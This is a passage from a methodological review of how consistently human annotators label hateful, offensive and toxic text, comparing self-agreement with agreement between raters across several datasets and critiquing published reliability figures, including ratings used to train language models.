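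A newer retest found even fewer flips. In *ToxiFrench*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) had their main annotator relabel 500 comments from French online forums, half of which had first been labelled toxic. The two labels matched for 97% to 98% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.96. The result comes from one person, and the description of the retest doesn't give the time between the two labellings.

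The annotator relabelled about four of the 250 toxic comments as non-toxic and about seven of the 250 non-toxic comments as toxic. Flips among non-toxic comments matter far more in the full dataset, because less than 5% of it is toxic. If she relabelled a set that was 4% toxic and flipped at the same rates, she would call about 6.6% toxic the second time, which would be considerable drift. However, seven comments are too few to establish such drift, and the non-toxic comments in the retest may have been harder than most.

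No one seems to have published a similar retest of safety labels for AI responses, so all of these harm figures are for text that people wrote.

### Consistency within a single form

Some papers report self-consistency without a retest. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) report that crowd workers were self-consistent 94.5% of the time. For each Twitter post, workers highlighted any language that was derogatory or incited violence, identified the group it targeted, and then said whether they believed the post was hateful. A worker was self-consistent if the final answer fitted the earlier ones.

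For example, a worker who found derogatory language and a target in a post but then called it harmless would fail the check. This can catch careless work, and Rahman and colleagues discarded the 274 posts with inconsistent answers. But all the answers came from the same form, so the figure doesn't measure whether anyone would give the same label later. A worker could decide in week one that a post attacks immigrants, decide in week three that it only complains about housing, and pass the check both times.

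The instructions probably raised the figure as well. Workers knew that if they called a post hateful without identifying both the hateful language and its target, the researchers would reject their work. So they had a financial reason to make their answers fit together, even if they weren't sure about the post.

### Why the rates differ

The table shows the retests side by side. Their kappas are only roughly comparable, because the mix of labels affects kappa and the 2025 value is an average over items.

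| Retest | Raters | Items | Wait | Same label | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023 | 22 crowd workers | 96 comments | 2 to 8 weeks | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, 2025 | 16 crowd workers | 50 items that earlier raters disagreed on | 2 weeks | 74.4% | 0.27 |
| Arhin and colleagues, one column | 2 authors | 100 random texts | At least 1 week | 91% | Not given |
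| Arhin and colleagues, three columns | 3 authors | The same 100 texts | At least 1 week | 86% to 89% | Not given |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | 8 trained students | 10% of the dataset | Not given | About 96% (estimate) | 0.89 |
| Delaval and colleagues | 1 annotator | 500 comments, half toxic | Not given | 97% to 98% | 0.96 |

The choice of items explains some of the difference. The disputed items in the 2025 study probably included many close to a rater's threshold, where flips are most common. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, the rescored texts also included some that the raters had disagreed on, and each rater's new scores correlated only moderately with the old ones.

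But selecting comments for disagreement can't be the only reason for a flip rate of one in four. The 2023 study instead used nearly all the comments in an existing test set, and its raters flipped just as often. Those comments may have been hard for other reasons, since they concerned divisive topics and raters had little guidance.

The abuse in *ConvAbuse* was probably easier to recognise. Messages to the chatbots were typically about five to seven words long, and only 16% of the abuse was implicit. The students could also see the earlier turns of the conversation, which would have helped them tell an insult from a complaint. A rater is less likely to change her mind about a crude sexual insult to a chatbot than about an implicit remark such as "They arrive, they get the flats, and we're not allowed to mention it."

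Training and supervision may also matter. Before the main labelling, Cercas Curry and colleagues revised their labelling scheme over three rounds of 100 examples and invited the students to discuss cases where agreement was low. The crowd workers in 2023 had only written instructions. Abercrombie and colleagues pointed to the expertise and closer supervision of the *ConvAbuse* annotators when comparing their own result with that paper's kappa of 0.89.

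The best evidence that flip rates depend on who is rating comes from comparing the 2023 retest with the single-label group in Arhin and colleagues' study. Neither study picked its items for disagreement, both included plenty of offensive material, and both waited at least a week before relabeling. Yet the crowd workers in the 2023 retest flipped on 25.5% of items, while the researchers in Arhin and colleagues' study flipped on 9%. The researchers had written their own guidelines and knew they were testing consistency, either of which could have made them more careful. The comparison is limited because the texts were different and only two researchers used the single label. The most consistent crowd worker repeated 91.6% of their labels, about the same as the researchers' average.

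Memory could also lower the measured flip rate, particularly in the two studies that don't give an interval. But for memory to explain the whole difference between a 25% flip rate and a 4% one, raters would have to remember and repeat 84% of their labels. In the Dutch survey study, only about 70% of people could repeat an answer after nine minutes. Unless the students relabelled messages almost immediately, memory can explain only part of their consistency.

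The rates also depend on what counts as a change. The French annotator could answer "maybe yes" or "maybe no" in the second round, and Delaval and colleagues merged these with "yes" and "no" before calculating agreement. She repeated her first answer without a "maybe" about 91% of the time, so counting a move from a definite label to a "maybe" as a flip would raise her flip rate from about 2% to about 9%. By contrast, Arhin and colleagues offered "undecided" as a separate label, so a rater who became less sure could change her label without reversing it.

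### Why one in four does not apply to a whole dataset

Probably fewer than a quarter of all the labels in a typical dataset would flip, because most comments in many datasets are obviously harmless. Arhin and colleagues count 1.8 million comments in Jigsaw, a widely used toxicity dataset, and classify 93% of them as normal. One of these normal comments is about selling a house on retirement and buying an old one in the South. Under the model of a flip described earlier, a rater would have to find that comment harmful about 15% of the time to flip on it one time in four.

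For a dataset like this, a flip rate of 25% is impossible unless the overall rate of harmful labels changes. If a rater calls 7% of comments harmful in each round, her flip rate can be at most 14%, which would happen if she called none of the same comments harmful both times. In a dataset that is 4% toxic, like most of ToxiFrench, the limit is 8%.

A more realistic estimate treats easy and difficult comments separately. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 difficult comments, whose labels flip 25% of the time, and 90,000 easy ones, whose labels flip 1% of the time. There would be 2,500 flips among the difficult comments and 900 among the easy ones, or 3.4% overall. Applying the 25% rate to the whole dataset would give 25,000 flips, more than seven times the actual number.

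However, the overall rate can make the labels look more reliable than they are. If the rater calls 7,000 of the 100,000 comments harmful in each round, half of the 3,400 flips must be from harmful to acceptable, which is 1,700 of her 7,000 harmful labels, or 24%. One in four would then be about right for the comments she first called harmful, though far too high for the dataset as a whole.

The size of this effect in practice depends on how many comments are difficult, which none of these retests measured. If flips were equally common in both directions, the estimated 4% flip rate for *ConvAbuse* would mean that about 9% of the abusive labels changed.

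## How self-agreement compares with agreement between people

Raters agree with themselves more often than with each other, but for hateful and offensive comments the difference is fairly small. In the 2023 retest of hate speech labels, Abercrombie and colleagues found that people repeated 74.5% of their own labels, while two different people gave the same label 64.2% of the time. For offensive language in 2025, Abercrombie and colleagues found 74.4% and 68.3%. If two of these raters disagree about the comment on the flats, they don't necessarily hold different views of it, because either of them might have labelled it differently two weeks later.

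### Studies that measured both

For hate speech, raters still agreed with themselves more than with each other after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.49 within raters and 0.29 between them. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) suggest in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, that kappa is often easier to understand as disagreement. Subtracting kappa from 1 gives the observed disagreement as a share of the disagreement expected by chance. These raters therefore contradicted themselves 51% as often as chance would predict, and each other 71% as often.

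The kappas from 2025 look much worse, at 0.27 within raters and 0.05 between them, but they are averages of values calculated separately for each item. If chance agreement was also calculated from each item's own labels, a between-rater kappa near zero was almost guaranteed. For example, if 70% of raters call a comment offensive, two raters picked at random will agree about as often as two random draws from those labels, which is how this calculation would define chance agreement. The between-rater values for all four tasks in the study fall between 0.02 and 0.07, which fits this explanation, so the raw percentages are a better guide.

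Trained raters agree more, both with themselves and with each other. *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2022) describes three datasets totalling over 180,000 items: English and Italian YouTube comments about Covid-19, and Slovenian Twitter posts on general topics. Raters labelled each item acceptable, inappropriate (vulgar but aimed at nobody), offensive or violent. They had written guidelines and online meetings, and the team tracked their agreement as they worked. Each item was meant to get two labels, usually from different people, but some Slovenian posts went to the same person twice.

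On those Slovenian posts, raters repeated 88% of their own labels and matched each other's 79% of the time. Weighted alpha was 0.79 within raters and 0.60 between them. Merging the three unacceptable categories into one raises the raw agreement slightly, to 90% and 81%. The YouTube comments have only between-rater figures, with an alpha of 0.60 for English and 0.59 for Italian, almost the same as for the Slovenian posts. The chapter doesn't give the retest interval, so some raters may have remembered their first answers.

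The gap also varied between categories. When a rater labelled a repeated post "offensive", the same rater chose that label again 85% of the time, while a different rater chose it 71% of the time. For "violent", the gap was only 7 points (69% and 62%). Violent posts are very rare, though, so these two percentages probably come from few examples.

The annotator who relabelled French forum comments for Delaval and colleagues agreed with herself on 97% to 98% of them. A second annotator labelled the same 500 comments and agreed with her on about 90% overall and about 97% of the toxic ones. If "toxic" means the 250 comments that she had called toxic, the two disagreed on roughly eight of those and on about 42 of the 250 she had called non-toxic. The second annotator would then have had a clearly lower threshold for calling a comment toxic, since most of their disagreements were over comments that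 only the second annotator called toxic.

An older and much larger comparison, the 2016 project by Mozetič and colleagues, concerns sentiment rather than harm. Alpha for English Twitter posts was 0.739 within raters and 0.613 between them, and for Slovenian posts it was 0.683 and 0.485. These figures come from thousands of repeated posts, and the margins of error are about 0.02 or less, so chance can't explain the gaps. The gap was far wider for posts about the stocks in the Dow Jones index, where alpha was 0.815 within raters and 0.438 between them. Mozetič and colleagues note that this task needs considerable knowledge of financial terms. Raters would produce this pattern if each had their own fixed idea of what a term implied.

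### What the gap means

In the model of a flip described earlier, the gap between self-agreement and agreement between people has an exact meaning. Each time a rater reads a particular comment, she calls it harmful with some probability, written *p*ⱼ for one rater and *p*ₖ for another.

The first rater gives the same label twice if she says harmful both times or acceptable both times, which has probability *p*ⱼ² + (1 − *p*ⱼ)². The same goes for the second rater with *p*ₖ. The two raters match each other with probability *p*ⱼ*p*ₖ + (1 − *p*ⱼ)(1 − *p*ₖ). Averaging their self-agreement and subtracting their agreement with each other leaves:

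average self-agreement − agreement with each other = (*p*ⱼ − *p*ₖ)²

The gap between raters' agreement with themselves and with each other therefore depends only on how much they differ in how often they call the comment harmful. If both raters call the comment about the flats harmful half the time, each agrees with herself 50% of the time and with the other rater 50% of the time, so their labels often conflict even though their views of the comment are identical. If one always calls it harmful and the other never does, each agrees with herself 100% of the time and they never agree with each other.

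Most pairs will be in between. Suppose one rater calls the comment harmful 90% of the time and the other 50%. Their self-agreement is 82% and 50%, which averages 66%, and they agree with each other 50% of the time. The gap is 16 points, which is the square of the difference between their rates (0.4). Uncertainty that both raters share lowers both measures equally, so it doesn't affect the gap.

The gap for a whole set of comments and raters is the average of these squared differences. For hate speech it was 10.3 points, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 32 percentage points between two people's probabilities (the square root of 0.103). For offensive language it was 6.1 points, or a typical difference of about 25 percentage points. The hate speech gap could come from similar differences in every comparison, or from firm and opposite views in about one comparison in ten and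 identical probabilities in the rest. Two rounds of labels from each person are too few to show which pattern is closer to the truth.

For tasks with more than two labels, the gap is half the sum of the squared differences, one for each label, so it still can't be negative.

On average, people whose thresholds don't change can't disagree with themselves more than they disagree with each other, so the disagreement rate between raters is a ceiling on their flip rate. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters with detailed guidelines agreed with each other 93.7% of the time. If they had relabelled the same posts under the same conditions, they should have flipped on at most 6.3%. In the three-dataset study, different raters gave matching labels to 80% of the English YouTube comments and 82% of the Italian ones, once the labels were merged into acceptable and unacceptable, so their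 flip rates should be at most 20% and 18%. A project that never ran a retest can calculate this ceiling from its existing agreement figure, though the actual flip rate could be anywhere below it.

### How much disagreement could come from flips

When hate speech raters labeled the same comments again two weeks later, they changed their labels on 25.5% of them. Two raters with identical probabilities of choosing each label for every comment would disagree just as often. Real pairs of raters disagreed on 35.8% of comments, so disagreement within one person was 71% as large as disagreement between people (25.5 ÷ 35.8). For offensive language, it was 81% as large (25.6 ÷ 31.7). Neither paper reports the 71% or 81% figure; both are calculated from the published agreement figures.

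The table gives the same calculation for the other studies, using raw agreement.

| Task and raters | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Gap in points | Flips as a share of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, crowd workers (2023) | 74.5% | 64.2% | 10.3 | 71% |
| Offensive language, crowd workers (2025) | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 | 81% |
| Unacceptable speech, Slovenian posts | 90% | 81% | 9 | 53% |
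| Toxicity, French comments | 97% to 98% | 90% | 7 to 8 | 20% to 30% |
| Sentiment, English posts | 78.2% | 67.5% | 10.7 | 67% |
| Sentiment, Slovenian posts | 70.8% | 59.7% | 11.1 | 72% |

In the four studies of harm, the gap between self-agreement and agreement between people stays between 6 and 10 points, while the flip rate ranges from about 2% to 26%. Perhaps training and supervision make people more consistent without bringing their thresholds much closer together. The evidence for this is weak because the four studies used different texts and instructions, and the French figures come from a single pair of annotators, only one of whom did a retest. A gap of this size is also not typical of labelling in general. It was 18 points for the posts about Dow Jones stocks and almost 20 for Polish posts in the same project.

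Researchers in other fields have long made similar comparisons. Food microbiologists often run yes-or-no tests for a particular bacterium in a sample. *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods* (Langton, Chevennement and colleagues, 2002) introduced the term "accordance" for agreement on such tests within one laboratory and "concordance" for agreement between laboratories. *Assessing Observer Agreement for Categorical Observations* (Gao, 2010) uses the coefficient of individual agreement, which compares disagreement between observers with disagreement between repeated readings by one observer. Agreement between two observers counts as satisfactory if the two kinds of disagreement are about equal. Earlier statisticians had developed the coefficient for continuous measurements. Gao extended it to yes-or-no and other categories and tested it on radiologists' readings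 of mammograms.

That standard makes sense for careful radiologists, but it could mislead a project that labels harm. By the shares in the table, the crowd workers who judged offensive language come closest to it and the French annotators are furthest away, even though the crowd workers disagreed on almost a third of comments and the French annotators on only 10%. A high share can mean that people have nearly the same views, or that each of them is so inconsistent that differences in their views add little disagreement. A project should check the flip rate itself before treating a high share as reassuring.

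The shares also depend on assumptions, including that raters don't repeat labels from memory. If the hate speech raters did so for 10% of comments, the true share would be 79%.

Another assumption is that nobody's threshold moves between the two rounds. If thresholds move, people flip more of their own labels but don't necessarily disagree more with each other, so the share comes out too high. The hate speech rater who repeated only 20% of her labels almost certainly broke this assumption, because a rater with fixed probabilities should repeat at least half. Without her, the average flip rate falls from 25.5% to 22.9%. Disagreement between raters would probably fall too, since she must have disagreed with many of the others in at least one round, but the paper doesn't report it without her.

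The calculation also treats the two readings as otherwise independent. If a rater is irritable one evening and judges every comment more harshly, her labels from that evening all shift in the same direction, much as they would if her threshold had temporarily changed. The samples are small, too. If agreement between people stayed the same, the seven-point margin of error in the self-agreement figure for hate speech would put the share anywhere from about 52% to 91%. The true range is probably narrower, because a sample with unusually inconsistent raters would also have lower agreement between people.

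### Agreement on individual comments

Individuals also tend to change their minds about the comments that divide people. For each comment in the hate speech retest, Abercrombie and colleagues compared the share of raters who repeated their label with how often different raters agreed. The correlation was 0.62, and with 96 comments the true value is plausibly between about 0.5 and 0.7. The squared-difference formula predicts a positive relationship, because a comment that leaves everyone unsure lowers both kinds of agreement.

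If the correlation were perfect, one measure could stand in for the other. It may fall short of this partly because people hold firm but opposing views on some comments, such as a remark about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Noise also weakens the correlation, because only 22 people labelled each comment twice, so a comment's self-agreement could easily be off by 18 points in either direction. Comments that name a group provide modest evidence that clarity affects both measures. Other things being equal, agreement between raters was about six points higher on these comments, nearly the same increase as for self-agreement.

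A similar pattern appears in work unrelated to harm. In *Reproducibility of the STARD checklist*, two reviewers twice scored research reports against a checklist of what a diagnostic test study should describe. One reviewer repeated 83% of their own scores and the other 82%, while the two agreed with each other 81% of the time in both rounds, so they were barely more consistent with themselves than with each other. Both had low self-agreement on the same six checklist points, and five of those were also among the points they disagreed about most. The inconsistency therefore seems to come more from the checklist than from differences between the reviewers.

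### Sorting items by both measures

If shared uncertainty lowers both kinds of agreement and settled differences lower only agreement between people, comparing the two might show why people disagree about an item. Abercrombie and colleagues propose a grid for this purpose, the reliability-stability matrix, in which "reliability" means agreement between raters and "stability" means raters' agreement with themselves. The percentages show how the 50 items in their test of offensive language were distributed across the grid.

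| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High self-agreement | Subjective: people hold different but settled views (18%) | Straightforward (38%) |
| Low self-agreement | Ambiguous or difficult, or poorly labelled (30%) | Systematic errors, or a change in people's values (14%) |

A project could use such a grid to decide how to handle disputed comments. It might keep every label for a subjective comment, because each one records somebody's real opinion, and add context or rewrite the guidelines for an ambiguous one. The grid did not show that social tasks, such as judging offence, are more subjective than linguistic ones, although Abercrombie and colleagues had expected it to. Offensive language had 18% of its items in the subjective quadrant, while entailment, a supposedly objective task, had 20%.

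The researchers then tested whether the names of the quadrants were right. Two postdoctoral researchers in language processing read the instructions and the items and labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They resolved disagreements by discussing them with a third researcher. If the names were right, items labelled subjective should have had higher self-agreement than ambiguous ones, and straightforward items should have had both high self-agreement and high agreement between people.

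The experts' labels predicted neither kind of agreement. The differences between the three groups were small, and differences at least that large would arise by chance about 26% of the time (H = 2.734, p = 0.26). The experts had also agreed little with each other on most tasks before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. Abercrombie and colleagues accept that the experiment failed to validate the grid as a way to separate subjectivity from ambiguity.

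A test with such unreliable expert labels could have failed even if the grid were sound. The items' positions on the grid were unreliable too. With 16 raters, the self-agreement of a single item has a standard error of about 11 points. The standard deviation across the offensive language items was 15 points, so chance alone would produce about half of the variance between items. Many items near the middle of the grid would probably fall in a different quadrant if other people labelled them.

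The names "subjective" and "ambiguous" can also mislead, and more data wouldn't solve this. Self-agreement shows whether a person's answer is settled, but not why. One rater may always read the comment about the flats as an attack on immigrants, while another always reads it as a complaint about the council. The comment would then count as subjective because both raters are consistent, even though its wording is ambiguous. A rater may also understand a comment but change their answer because they have no firm view on whether it is harmful, and that comment would count as ambiguous.

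*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, asked annotators to classify their own disagreements as errors, as subjective, or as "orthogonal", meaning that the different answers were all correct at once. Annotators had originally given exactly the same answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. With errors corrected and orthogonal answers counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. The annotators marked most of the remaining disagreements as subjective.

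These annotators usually called a disagreement subjective because they had interpreted the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. An expert using the three labels from the 2025 study might well have called the same comment ambiguous. The annotators know more about their own reasons than an outside expert does, but they may be inclined to defend their answers. A retest would show whether each annotator keeps to the same interpretation.

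### When self-agreement is the lower figure

Items with high agreement between raters and low self-agreement are puzzling, because under the squared-difference formula, self-agreement can't be lower than agreement between raters. A comment that everyone finds clear should get the same label from everyone in both rounds. When self-agreement is lower, either the sample is misleading or one of the assumptions behind the formula has failed.

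If raters' thresholds drift between rounds, raters can agree with each other more than with their own earlier labels. When agreement between raters is averaged over the two rounds, self-agreement minus agreement between raters equals the average squared difference between people's probabilities of calling an item harmful, minus the average squared change in each person's own probability. The result is negative when people have changed more than they differ from each other. Suppose every rater calls a certain joke harmful 10% of the time in the first round and 90% of the time in the second. Two raters will agree 82% of the time in either round, but each will agree with their own earlier label only 18% of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues mention #MeToo and Black Lives Matter as events that might change a whole population's judgements in this way.

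Sampling error is a more ordinary explanation, and it probably accounts for much of the 14% of offensive language items in that quadrant. An item only has to fall slightly on the wrong side of one dividing line to end up there. In the sentiment project, the Serbian posts had an alpha of 0.205 within raters and 0.329 between them, but the first figure comes from only 182 posts and the second from 1,880. The margin of error for the larger sample is about 0.04, which suggests about 0.13 for the smaller one, so the lower agreement within raters could easily be due to chance.

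The figures for self-agreement and agreement between raters may also come from different people. Mozetič and colleagues compiled about 70,000 posts containing emojis, in all 13 languages. Alpha was 0.544 within raters and 0.597 between them. About 20,000 of the posts were Spanish, and one very inconsistent person had labelled nearly all the Spanish data. Most of the repeated Spanish posts had gone back to the same person, so they lowered self-agreement but hardly affected agreement between raters. Without the Spanish posts, self-agreement rose to 0.720 and agreement between raters stayed at 0.598.

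To avoid this problem, a project should calculate both figures from the same people and the same items. To measure agreement between people, Vanbelle and colleagues suggest taking one reading from each person, either the first or one chosen at random. If the order of a person's readings makes no difference, the choice shouldn't affect the result. For labels of harm, it is also worth comparing one rater's first-round label with another rater's second-round label. If everyone has drifted in the same direction, agreement will be lower across rounds than within them. In the joke example, it would fall from 82% within rounds to 18% across them.

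## Unclear items, unsettled opinions and inattention

A rater can label the same comment differently in two rounds even if her standards haven't changed. The comment may be so close to her threshold that a slightly different reading changes the label. She may have no opinion about it until she has to label it, and then form a new one each time. Or she may misread it in one of the rounds.

Unclear items, unsettled opinions and inattention each flip labels in both directions, so counting flips can't separate them. But they should produce different patterns. A comment near an annotator's threshold in week one should still be near it in week three, so her score on a graded scale should move only a little. If she forms her opinion on the spot, her score could fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on what comes to mind. Careless reading should also produce wrong labels on items that nobody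 finds hard.

### Close calls

The best evidence on close calls comes from a study of moral judgments, not harm labels. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people on Prolific which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and how long they had waited. Each session had 60 choices, and people could do ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared repeatedly, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

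In the larger of two experiments, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. Three of the repeated choices were easy. Over 99% of all answers to them favoured the same patient, and people made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three choices divided people, who made their own usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. Allowing for differences between people, two answers from the same person to one of these harder choices would conflict roughly one time in five, not far below the flip rate of one in four for crowd workers judging hate speech.

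Boerstler and colleagues tested whether close calls caused the instability by estimating how much weight each person gave each feature and using those weights to score the two patients. On the controversial choices, people were less stable when their scores for the two patients were closer together (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores). Part of that correlation is built in, because the repeated choices helped determine the weights, so switching between two patients would push the patients' estimated scores together. The amount of information doesn't seem to explain the instability. In one of the easy choices, the patients differed on all five features, as in the controversial ones, and people were still 99% stable.

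People disagreed with each other much more than with themselves. On the controversial choices, two people picked at random would disagree 40% to 50% of the time, and people changed their own answers a little over two-fifths as often as that. For the crowd workers' hate speech labels, the figure was 71%. Boerstler and colleagues also compared statistical models that predict people's choices, and found a much smaller gap. Models fitted to one person's separate sessions agreed on 80% of predictions, and models of different people agreed on 73%. However, each single-session model was fitted to only about 60 choices, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Even when the choices followed a perfectly consistent rule, single-session models agreed only 89% of the time, so this comparison understates how consistent people are.

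People also change their answers to other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that, on three different measures, answers to such dilemmas were about as stable as responses to the statements on two moral questionnaires. Most people who changed their answers did not seem to have found a reason to.

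Someone labelling harm usually judges one comment rather than choosing between two patients, but can face the same kind of balancing. For example, a rater may find the hostile and harmless readings of the remark about the flats almost equally convincing. Arhin and colleagues likewise named implicit offence as a source of inconsistency in their own labels.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Survey researchers have long suspected that some people have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

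The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. Such a preference can change with the wording of the question. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. A rater who has just read about a family on a housing waiting list might take the comment about the flats as a complaint, but after ten posts attacking migrants she might take it as another attack.

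Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They argue that many of these ratings don't reflect genuine preferences, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine the ratings. They distinguish non-attitudes, which give a model nothing to learn, from weak preferences, such as that of someone who picks the same answer 75% of the time, which a model can usefully learn.

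Their first evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models. They rated the answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The scores measure how much people liked an answer, not how harmful they thought it was.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them by likely cause:

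| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 (9%) | An answer that just repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

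These percentages describe only pairs with a large gap between scores. A flip rate can't be calculated from the 44 without knowing how many identical pairs got similar scores. One person's three scores for "Hello" also form three pairs, which may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

The classification depends heavily on the judgement of Ghafouri and colleagues. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might plausibly have about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content ended up in that category. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

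They describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but many of the pairs may not be retests. After the opening turn of each conversation, people saw two answers from the same model side by side. If the model produced the same text twice, they would have scored identical answers at the same time. In one published example, a person thanks the model for its advice and gets a reply about tips on investing, which they scored once at 100 and once at 50. They are unlikely to have received that reply word for word in two separate conversations. Perhaps they gave different scores because the task invited them to compare. The opening turn showed answers from up to four models, so a score of 10 for a greeting could also mean that the greetings beside it were better.

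### Two rates for the same dataset

The paper gives two very different rates of inconsistency for PRISM. In its main table, 136 of 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix that uses the same cutoffs for similarity and score gap, the figure is 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%).

The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the comparison in the appendix probably matched prompts without checking whether the answers matched. People began each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations by scoring up to four models' answers to one prompt. Kirk and colleagues' published totals imply roughly 42,000 pairs of answers from these opening turns alone, close to the number in the appendix. Different scores within such a pair don't show inconsistency, because the person may simply like one model's answer more than the other's.

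The same problem probably affects the claim that a typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure appears in the main table, but 683 pairs spread over almost 1,400 people would leave most raters with one pair or none. The lower rate of 19.9% is more credible, though it may still overstate inconsistency, since 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had answers that weren't identical.

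### Different wording, different score

The other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), is about harm. In it, 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an AI system answered them helpfully and accurately. Each person scored every prompt once, typically in a session of about an hour, so we can't tell from the data whether anyone would give the same score later.

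Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning and compared each person's scores within each pair. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, 22% for two about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for two about overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor. One rater gave 100 to one reactor prompt and 0 to the other. In an extra survey of 15 people, two (about 13%) had gaps of at least 15 points.

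The similar prompts may not have been equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Two similar prompts could therefore be versions that were meant to differ in harm. The reactor prompts got average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. Each person saw the prompts in a random order, so random wavering should have roughly cancelled out across about 90 people. Raters as a group evidently thought one prompt was worse, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms.

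The app prompts are better evidence of unsettled opinions. Their averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), yet more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart. A gap that large is hard to explain by a small change in how severe a prompt seems. But some raters may have had firm, opposing views about which prompt was worse, and only a second round with the same wording could rule that out.

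### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters saw less harm. Raters in the more consistent half gave scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If the same holds for raters who flip their labels, removing unreliable raters would also make a dataset's labels stricter.

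But Ghafouri and colleagues define inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation expected in a random group of that person's scores. A low ratio counts as consistent. Yet prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one is distinguishing between them, as the task requires, but she looks less consistent by this measure than someone who gives both 90.

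The top of the scale makes this worse, because strict raters' scores bunch up at the maximum. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts about violence at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five about petty cheating at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. A strict rater agrees about which are worse but scores everything 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. Her scores for violence become 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio for violence is about 0.26 for the lenient rater and 0.11 for the strict one. Dividing by each person's own variation doesn't remove the effect, so strict raters can look more consistent even if nobody would change any scores in a retest.

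The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, and gives the details in an appendix. For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 separating harmful from not harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

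The 18.6% appears to come from adding these together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, it includes the effect of keeping only the inconsistent raters, which no project would do. Even the 11.3% is hard to interpret, because panels of five will often split differently on a borderline prompt by chance, and the appendix doesn't show how many labels would change if a random half of the raters were dropped. The raters who remain after filtering are also stricter, so many of the changes may come from replacing lenient thresholds with strict ones rather than from removing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering would improve a trained model.

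They also found almost no relationship between the ratio and a rater's age, politics, education or personality, so a project couldn't use these traits to screen out raters with high ratios in advance.

### Careless reading

Inattention would be a simpler explanation for all these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who passed attention checks and gave sensible scores to clear cases. They add that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain.

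Li and colleagues used three attention checks and excluded the eight people who failed any of them, but passing is limited evidence of careful reading. Someone who read carelessly 10% of the time would still pass all three at least 73% of the time. The link between inattention and content is also ambiguous, at least in PRISM. People would rate greetings and thanks without much thought, so a rater may be careless about "Hello" because she has no opinion of it.

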